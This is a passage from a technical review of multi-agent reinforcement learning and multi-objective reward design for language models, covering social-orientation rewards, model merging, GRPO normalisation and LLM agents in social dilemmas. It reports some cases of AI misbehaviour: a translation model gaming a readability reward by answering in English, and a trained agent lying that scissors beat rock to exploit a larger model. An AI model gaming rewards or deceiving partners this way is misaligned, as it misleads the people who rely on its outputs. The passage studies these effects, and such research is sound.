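When all agents aimed for 45°, they did little better than selfish agents. In HarvestPatch they divided the reward almost equally, but the total was small. Similarly, two agents that defect on each other in the prisoner's dilemma get only 1 each, yet this equal division meets their 45° target.

Agents that all aimed for 90° earned much more in total, but McKee and colleagues found that most of them gave up nearly all reward while a few specialised in collecting it. They can't all reach 90°, because in every group at least one agent must earn at least as much as the others' average, which puts that agent at 45° or below. Total return doesn't reflect how unequally the reward is split, so the researchers also compared the median agent's return, which was 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures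 were 14.4 and 4.2.

They conclude that mixed populations learn better all-round policies. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of the average target, because no uniform population had a target of 60° or 75°, where the mixed populations did best. At 45°, the only average tested in both types, mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones 666, a difference well within the variation between runs. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

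Agents with different targets behaved differently. The researchers studied one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean target of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the picking across patches. In Cleanup, agents cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode for every 10° added to their target, and those with higher targets tended to go and clean while apples were still in view.

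Guo and colleagues later tested the same objective with uniform targets in nine games. In Clean Up, the return was 0 at 0°, 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. In the open version of Harvest, it was 80, 68 and 255 at the same angles. The 45° target again helped little in these two dilemmas, although it came close to the best result in a two-player coin-collecting game. Both studies chose w by testing altruistic agents, and a different w might have suited the 45° target better.

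A 90° target also has a drawback, since an agent can reach it only by earning nothing. In open Harvest, agents trained on a fully shared reward earned 420, while agents with a 90° target earned 255. The agents with a 90° target left about 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 for the shared-reward agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents with a 90° target avoided picking apples so that others could have them.

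### Learning from varied partners

An agent that trains only with selfish partners may never learn how to treat a cooperative one. Madhushani and colleagues therefore used the weighted-sum version to create a range of partners. They gave four agents angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° and trained them in repeated versions of the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. A negative angle means the agent gains when others lose.

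Players in these games walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red resources, which stand for defection. When two players meet, the proportions they carry determine their payoffs. Agents with higher angles collected more green resources. Four selfish agents trained for comparison behaved much alike. In Externality Mushrooms, agents with low angles mostly ate the mushrooms that benefit only the eater, while agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others.

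The researchers then froze these partners and trained a new, entirely selfish agent against them. What it learned depended on the game:

- **Stag hunt.** It cooperated with cooperators and defected with defectors. An agent trained only with selfish partners always defected.
- **Chicken.** It gave way to aggressive partners and took advantage of cautious ones.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** It always defected, because each partner either cooperated or defected regardless of what it did.

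The last result follows from the weights. At 60° and 75°, k is 1.7 and 3.7, well above the 2/3 at which an agent cooperates with anyone, so a selfish agent has no reason to treat these partners well. A partner aiming for 45° might have rewarded cooperation, but the study didn't include one.

Finally, the new agents met partners they had never seen, including some that played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The table gives their average scores on a scale where the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The last two columns are for agents that had also trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners.

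| Game | Varied partners | Selfish partners | Varied, with earlier versions | Selfish, with earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

When training did not include earlier versions, varied partners helped a little in the stag hunt, made almost no difference in the mushroom game, and were a disadvantage in the other two games. They were a disadvantage in all four games when training did include earlier versions. Madhushani and colleagues claim only that this diversity sometimes improves performance with new partners, and even this claim depends on small differences. They point out that most test partners in chicken tended to defect, so an agent that had learned to exploit cooperators had little advantage.

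### Seeing and comparing others' rewards

Calculating any of these objectives requires the other agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues object to training on the group's total partly because privacy may keep it hidden, but their own agents see every other player's fading total at every step, so the objection applies to their method too. McKee and colleagues describe agents that act only on their view of the map. Such agents need the others' rewards to calculate their objective during training, but not afterwards. An agent can also estimate the others' rewards from its own experience, as the section on reward exchange describes. Even visible rewards can be a poor training signal, and Wei and colleagues list the noise from other agents' rewards among the limits of their method.

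The rewards must also be comparable, which was easy in these experiments because an apple was worth 1 to everyone. If the partner's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were recorded on a scale ten times as large, the weighted-sum agent would become more generous, cooperating with a cooperator once its angle reached about 4° instead of 34°. The agent that aims for 45° would become less generous, because mutual cooperation would now count as a division of 3 to 30, and it would need a w of about 20 to cooperate, up from 2.55.

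McKee and colleagues point out that the angle stays the same if all rewards change by the same factor. However, if both players' payoffs are ten times as large, w must also be ten times as large for the penalty to have the same effect. None of these studies offers a way to compare rewards that mean different things to different agents.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states the main worry, which is that rational agents will exploit one that cooperates unconditionally. A robust agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weighted-sum agent with an angle above 34° doesn't stop, but an inequity-averse agent with β above 0.4 does, as does an agent that aims for 45° with a large enough w.

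This protection is weaker in larger groups. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, since cooperation in Cleanup required every agent in the group to have the guilt penalty. This is probably because a clean river benefits everyone, so a guilty agent that is ahead of some of its group can't help them without also helping the free-riders. The reward angle has a similar weakness because it uses the average reward of the other agents, which can hide one agent that takes far more than its share.

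Punishment is one possible way to deal with free-riders. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to enforce restraint, though much reward was lost to fines. But not every kind of concern for others leads agents to punish. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, and they consider this a limitation because punishment helps maintain cooperation among people.

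Hughes and colleagues expect that a hybrid approach will be necessary. A group might include both guilty agents that clean and envious agents that punish, but someone would have to choose the proportions, and the best proportions may differ between games. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary methods to search for a good mix of orientations. The search would also have to test each mix against selfish newcomers, because a mix chosen only for its return among its own members could still be easy to exploit.

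## Rewarded soups: merging language models trained on different rewards

A language model can be treated as a reinforcement learning agent. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers usually train such a model first to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and finally to earn reward for its own answers. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people would prefer from their choices between pairs of answers.

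A single reward model rarely covers everything people want. A summary, for instance, should leave out nothing important and also contain nothing false. The usual approach is to give each reward $R_i$ a fixed weight and train on the sum. For a prompt x and a response y, the model then maximises the average of

$$\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The last term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. All these rewards are for the same response, and no other agent receives one, so they are not own and social rewards, and the relative weight k doesn't apply. But every new set of reward weights still requires another training run, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters.

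### One copy per reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed averaging models instead of rewards. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from one pretrained model.
2. Make a copy for each reward, and train each copy on that reward alone.
3. Choose weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and average the copies' parameters: $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$.
4. Test the averaged model on sample prompts, and repeat step 3 with other weights until the compromise is satisfactory.

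If a parameter is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.3 when the second copy has a weight of 0.25. Two training runs therefore give a range of models, and a user who changes their mind needs only a new average. The merged model is the same size as the original, so it takes no more compute to run.

Rame and colleagues compared rewarded soups with weighted-sum training on several tasks. For summaries, they used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and two reward models, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. For image captions, the rewards were BLEU1 and ROUGE, which measure how well a caption matches captions written by people. The hypervolumes in the table here measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

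| Task | Merged models | Weighted-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Merging did about 8% worse than weighted-sum training on news articles and about as well on the other two tasks, with far fewer training runs. For an image generator with two reward models that scored beauty, merging gave a better Pareto front. In a simulated walking task, where one reward was for speed alone and the other also penalised effort, an agent trained on the equally weighted sum did slightly better than the merged agents.

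Some of the tests were easy. In one, the researchers averaged four copies of a chat assistant, each trained with a different reward model, but all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, so there was little to trade off. In a harder test, they trained three copies of a model to locate objects in pictures, rewarding one for small objects, one for medium and one for large. Training on small objects made the model worse at large ones, and averaging the three copies equally produced a model that performed only as well as the original.

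### When parameters can be averaged

The method depends on a condition called linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_j$ and all weights, the merged model has to satisfy

$$R_j\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_j(\theta_i).$$

The right-hand side is the average reward a user would get if a copy were picked at random to answer each prompt. Merging therefore has to do at least as well as the coin toss between two policies described in the section on gridworlds.

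Nothing guarantees this, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. The parameters (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. Averaging distorts the output much less when the two sets of parameters are close together. The pairs (2, 2) and (2.1, 1.9) multiply the input by 4 and 3.99, and their average multiplies it by 3.9975.

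This is why all the copies have to start from the same pretrained model, which keeps them close together during fine-tuning. The condition fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues prove that it approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and rely on experiments for other cases. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) lists fine-tuning on different rewards as one of the few known cases where it holds.

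Even when the condition holds, the merged model may not be on the Pareto front. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The best parameters are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second. Their average, (2, 0), scores −2 and −5, which is better than the expected scores of −4 and −10 from picking one of the two at random. But (1.6, −0.25) scores −1.92 and −4.21, which is better than the average on both rewards. With equal weights, the best choice is (2, −0.6), because the second reward depends more strongly on the second parameter, y, than the first reward does, and simple averaging does not account for this.

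Their remedy is to train each copy on a mixture that leans towards one reward. In the example, the first copy puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two rewards, and the second does the reverse. The average of these copies is about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best choice. However, extreme preferences now lie outside the range between the copies. Matching the weights of someone who cares only about the first reward would require adding three times the first copy and subtracting twice the second, which gives about (1, 0.06) instead of (1, 1).

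### Merging and joint training since 2025

The difference between merging and weighted-sum training depends on how long the copies train separately. If each copy takes one small step along its own gradient and the designer then takes their weighted average, the result is the same as one step on the weighted sum. The results differ only if the copies continue separately, because each then computes its gradients at different parameter values.

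Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merge the copies trained on different rewards every m steps and restart all of them from the average. If m is 1, this is weighted-sum training, and if m is the length of the run, it is a rewarded soup. They argue that a value in between may be best, because it lets each copy learn skills for its own reward without drifting too far from the others. Their theory assumes convex losses, which language models don't have, and it doesn't show how to choose m. Merging during training also loses the main convenience of a soup, which is that the weight on each reward can be chosen after training.

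Other recent comparisons mostly favour joint training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests several methods on three qualities of an answer. Two of the methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
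|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Merged DPO copies | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| Joint DPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| PPO on the equally weighted sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |

Joint DPO beat the merged copies on all three qualities. PPO on the sum did best on helpfulness but made the model less honest and less truthful than it had been before training. The paper blames the use of a single summed reward. However, the three scores add up to 1.11 for PPO and 1.15 for the merged copies, so PPO may simply have failed to find the best policy for its own equal weights. (The test scores may also be on a different scale from the rewards used in training.)

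Merging can fail badly when the copies have learned different skills. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged mathematics and programming experts fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B. As the programming expert's share grew, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no average matched both experts. When a model that reasons at length was merged with one that answers briefly, the merged model lost the ability to switch between styles on request. Both problems eased when each copy trained on 70% of its own material and 30% of the other's, an approach similar to the mixed rewards in *Bone Soups*. These copies learned by imitating examples instead of maximising a reward, so the result may not carry over fully to rewarded soups.

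Joint training also outperformed merging in *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which tested a network that makes decisions in a single pass instead of generating text. One model trained on everyone's data achieved 120% of the gains made by four specialists, while the best merge that hadn't been tuned on the test items achieved 64%. The joint model could exceed 100% because it learned from all four sets of data, while each specialist learned from only one.

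Merging still has the advantage when the user's preferences are unknown. *Merge and Guide* (2025) cautions that most merging research aims to combine many skills in one model, where interference is often mild, while objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Good merging weights also take some effort to find. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to find them for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. This method reached a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 settings.

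### How normalisation changes the weights

Joint training also has a difficulty, because the algorithm's effective weights may differ from the ones the designer chose. The problem is easy to see in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models. GRPO needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

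Practitioners usually add multiple rewards together before this step. Suppose one reward is either 0 or 10, the other is either 0 or 1, and a group contains one response of each kind.

| Rewards | Sum | Advantage if the sum is normalised | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

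If the algorithm normalises the sum of the rewards, the larger reward almost entirely determines the advantage, and a response that earns only the smaller one gets a strongly negative advantage. Normalising each reward before adding them gives them equal weight. The imbalance is already present when the rewards are added, and normalising the sum hides it by making the advantages look well scaled.

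*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward's influence on the advantage depends on how much that reward varies. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. In the table, this is 0.995 for the larger reward and about 0.1 for the smaller one. MO-GRPO normalises each reward first, which makes both correlations 0.71.

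One test of MO-GRPO used translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese, it learned to score well on readability by answering in simple English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training.

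Most of this advantage came from avoiding one loophole, which was answering in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for this, the share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the GRPO translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, and the MO-GRPO translations 74.0% of the time. In a third task, where the rewards opposed each other, MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best behaviour in such a case, but it is hard to distinguish from learning nothing.

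Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward first, then normalise the resulting advantages across the whole batch of prompts. They argue that GRPO loses information. If a prompt has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it wins on one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for winning on both as for winning on one. They also claim that GDPO can learn from a group of responses that all have the same total reward, such as three that earn (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the two normalised rewards cancel in this example, so the advantages are zero with either method.

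The table gives some of their results. AIME is a hard mathematics competition. On its problems, the models also received a reward for keeping each response within 4,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, using software tools | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
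| | Responses too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Responses too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every row, although GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other mathematics tests. Each reward in the AIME experiments was either 0 or 1, so a difference in range can't explain the gap there.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation also changes the rewards' relative weights, because a unit of reward then counts for more when the reward varies less. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that two responses with the same weighted sum can get different advantages after this normalisation. If the two rewards were an agent's own and its partner's, equal weights after normalisation would set k to the standard deviation of the agent's reward divided by that of its partner's. With the numbers from the first table, k would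 be 10 if the partner had the smaller reward. k would also change from prompt to prompt and over the course of training. A designer who wants a gain of 10 to count ten times as much as a gain of 1 should therefore not normalise the rewards this way.

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies random noise when a reward barely varies, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues got nearly the same results by measuring each reward's typical spread once, before training, and dividing by that throughout. This keeps the exchange rate between rewards fixed, but the estimate may be wrong for new kinds of text.

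### Weights that have little effect

Changing the weights deliberately can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a weight of 1 on correct answers and lower and lower weights on length. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They suggest that a model optimizes the easier reward whatever the weights are.

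Normalisation may be another reason. If all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, their summed rewards differ only because of length, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the length weight. With GDPO, if one response in 16 is too long, its normalised length reward is −3.9. Halving the weight still leaves −1.9, which is larger in magnitude than the normalised reward for a correct answer when half the group is correct.

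Changing the reward worked better than changing the weights. The researchers gave the length reward only if the answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer received nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while 12.3% of responses were too long. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the share of long responses, as expected. This reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original two, because the reward for brevity depends on correctness.

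*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other's gradients, and proposes combining policies instead. Rewarded soups also avoid this interference, since each copy learns from one reward, but they are still sensitive to reward scale. Multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by 10, so the copy trained on it can move further from the original model. The average then leans towards that copy even though λ hasn't changed.

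### Merging a selfish model with a cooperative one

No known work merges the parameters of a selfishly trained model with those of a cooperatively trained one, although such work may exist. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) comes close by training one cooperating and one defecting policy for each agent and taking a weighted combination of the two, though it apparently combines their action choices rather than their parameters. A higher weight on the cooperating policy makes the agent more cooperative, but a weight of 0.6 doesn't make it twice as cooperative as 0.3.

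*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a paper on social dilemmas, describes agents based on Qwen2.5-7B that could be merged. Some learned from their own reward (k = 0) and others from the sum of both players' rewards (k = 1). Merging one of each would give a range of models in between, but λ alone would not show how cooperative each one is.

The experiments on summaries and captions are weak evidence of how these models would behave in a game, because a reward model scores a response without reacting to it. A partner in a game does react, so a small change in behaviour can have a large effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9, and a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 in total, and one that always defects earns 14. A merged agent that cooperated with 90% probability in each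 round would eventually defect, after which the partner would never cooperate again, so its expected return is only 17.3. Choosing one of the two original agents at random before the game, with a 90% chance of picking the cooperator, would give 28.4. The averaging condition therefore fails here, even though the merged agent behaves only slightly differently from the cooperator.

Training with other learners further complicates merging. If each copy trains with partners like itself, the selfish copy encounters mostly mutual defection and the cooperative copy mostly cooperation. The merged model may then face situations that neither copy has seen, such as a partner that cooperates at first and then stops. A proper test would compare merged models with models trained directly at intermediate values of k, using both fixed partners and partners that keep learning.

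## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Language models often cooperate in games they haven't been trained to play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether models still cooperate after being trained on their own reward. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three two-player games, and every model learned to play greedily in every game.

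### What training on own reward does

Each game lasts ten rounds:

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, so that a model can't simply recall what it has read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents see all the values.
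- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends a message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their proposals.

In Trust-and-Split, the pair does best if the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing. The other agent then gets 100, and since each agent has the winning hand half the time, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 per round.

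The temptation to take coins is small, because an agent with the losing hand gains 1 for every coin it takes while its partner loses 10. A relative weight of k = 0.1 on the partner's reward is enough to make sharing worthwhile, compared with 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained on their own reward still averaged 27.5. They told each other their hands truthfully but then asked for all the coins.

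Selfish agents that remember earlier rounds can do better than this, for example by playing tit-for-tat. But the training method, a version of GRPO, treats the partner as part of the environment and does not account for how the partner's behaviour will change in response to the agent.

The resulting agents can exploit much larger models. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed and which used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

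### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment keeps own reward as the goal but takes account of how the partner learns. It assumes that the partner chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. An agent can then encourage helpful actions by making them pay for the partner. Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models as follows:

1. Let two agents play many complete games. The games in a group share the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split, so differences in return come from what the agents do.
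2. For each round, calculate each agent's advantage, which is its return from that round on minus the average return in the other games of the group.
3. Add up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with less weight on older ones.
4. Multiply this sum by the partner's advantage in the current round, scale the result, and add it to the agent's own advantage.
5. If the total is positive, make what the agent wrote in that round more likely. If it is negative, make it less likely.

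With $A_t$ for the agent's advantage in round t and $B_t$ for its partner's, the total is

$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\,B_t\sum_{j<t}\gamma^{\,t-j}A_j.$$

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and defecting now would give the agent an advantage of 1 and its partner an advantage of −3. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the total is 1 − 4.86 = −3.86, and training discourages defection. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is 1 + 4.86 = 5.86, and training encourages it. The agent therefore learns to cooperate after rounds that went well for it and to retaliate after rounds that went badly.

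The factor in front of $B_t$ works like a relative weight k that changes with the history of the game. Here it is 1.62 after the good round and −1.62 after the bad one. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards keeps k = 1 whatever its partner has done. The table shows the difference in Trust-and-Split, using average rewards per round over eight training runs.

| Agent trained on | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
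|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards do best with each other and worst against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain less from cooperation but are better protected against a greedy partner. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 when paired with agents trained the same way.

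When trained on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a new agent learned to cooperate because acting greedily no longer increased its reward. But the method doesn't make agents generous. When paired with agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards, Advantage Alignment agents took more than an equal share, 44.9 compared with 37.1.

The extra term prevents greedy play. With β = 0 and everything else unchanged, all runs became greedy. But the researchers had to choose β separately for each game. If β is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly itself, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Training also requires the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. The successful runs all used Qwen2.5. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

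### Fine-tuning with a moral reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward itself. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. It played against tit-for-tat or against another model that was also learning, and saw only the previous round. The researchers compared four rewards:

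- **Game.** The agent's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian.** The sum of both payoffs, so k = 1.
- **Deontological.** A penalty ξ for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise zero.
- **Game plus deontological.** The agent's own payoff minus the same penalty.

The table shows which action earns the most reward in the current round alone. Defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, so the penalty in the combined reward must be above 1 to change which action earns the most.

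| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game | defect | defect |
| Utilitarian | cooperate | cooperate |
| Deontological | cooperate | either |
| Game plus deontological, ξ > 1 | cooperate | defect |

The utilitarian agent has the same weakness as the agents trained on the sum in Trust-and-Split. The combined reward protects the agent by leading it to play tit-for-tat, but this reward relies on a rule written for this game, "Don't defect against a cooperator." The rule is easy to check when there are two actions but hard in a negotiation, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are specific to an environment. Advantage Alignment needs no such rule because it uses only returns.

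Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned the moral strategies, and that moral rewards could make it give up a selfish strategy it had learned. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the model learned to act morally in general, since players in those games still choose from a small table of payoffs. A game like Trust-and-Split, where agents talk and can lie, would be a harder test.

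The training prompt included the instruction to aim for "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward was moral. A model that learned the utilitarian strategy therefore learned to act against the literal wording of its instructions. This may be what a developer wants, but it could surprise a user who gives the same instruction.

Developers can also train agents by imitation. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example decisions generated from two utility functions, one for a purely selfish agent and one for an agent that gives some weight to a moral point of view.

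### The moral hazard experiment

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (July 2026) tested models without further training, using a text game based on moral hazard in teams. This problem arises when one member makes an effort that is hard to observe and others get much of the benefit. In the game, each agent has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by giving up some reward to make a query. An agent can either make the query and post a warning or answer a simple question of its own for a reward of 0.35.

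In the main test of incentives, a scripted partner removed all uncertainty. If the agent made the query, the team succeeded. If it answered its own question, the team failed. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. With a query cost of c, querying changed the agent's own payoff by

$$\alpha - 0.35 - c.$$

At c = 0.10, a selfish agent should make the query only when its share α is above 0.45. The group gains from the query whatever the share. If α is 0.40, for example, the agent loses 0.05 by querying and its partner gains 0.60, so any k above about 0.08 makes the query worthwhile.

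Malenfant varied the share and the cost independently and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models: Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta and Nemotron-3 Ultra from Nvidia. When asked which action paid more, four of the models were always right, and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time.

Their choices differed much more. Fable 5 still queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying was worse for the agent itself, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. The table shows query rates for three of the models near the point where a selfish agent should switch.

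| Model | Querying loses 0.05 | No difference | Querying gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private payoff almost exactly. Fable 5 and Muse queried more than half the time at every share and cost, though Muse queried more often when its share was high.

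No single weight on its partner's reward fits Opus 4.8's behaviour. It queried in only 14.8% of decisions where the loss was 0.05, so it must have queried in more than 46.3% of those where the loss was larger. An agent with a fixed k would instead stop querying as the loss grew.

### Understanding, obedience and cooperation

Malenfant concludes that understanding payoffs, following an assigned private objective and being willing to cooperate are distinct properties. A single choice can't reveal all three, because a model that queries at a private loss may have miscalculated, or it may have understood the loss and accepted it to help its partner. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, their answers to separate questions about the payoffs rule out miscalculation. In some of their written reasons, the models also acknowledged the loss and gave priority to preventing the partner's unsafe choice.

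A model that queries when its share is high isn't necessarily cooperative either, because a selfish agent would do the same. Only decisions where private and group interests conflict can distinguish a cooperative model from a selfish one. Each time a model cooperates in those decisions, it departs from its private objective, so whether a high cooperation rate counts as a success depends on what the designer wanted.

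Even then, the result may not generalise. In the full version of the game, where the partner was another copy of the model and success depended on both, Fable 5 queried 55.6% of the time when queries carried no penalty and only 5.6% when they carried a penalty of 0.15. It never achieved team success. It may have been willing to accept the penalty only when the benefit was certain.

Team success is a poor measure of cooperation too. Malenfant automatically rewrote Muse's prompt to raise its score, and its team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompt relied on this pattern, so no agent needed a warning. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

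A model may also cooperate out of habit, whether or not anyone benefits. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using only prompts. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and a total of 20 units each when p is above one half.

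At p = 0 there is no disaster to prevent, so contributing loses the player money and helps nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table shows the average contribution per player under the original prompt and under a neutral prompt with an added statement that only the player's own cash mattered.

| Model | p = 0, original prompt | p = 0, own cash only | p = 0.1, own cash only | p = 0.9, own cash only |
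|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
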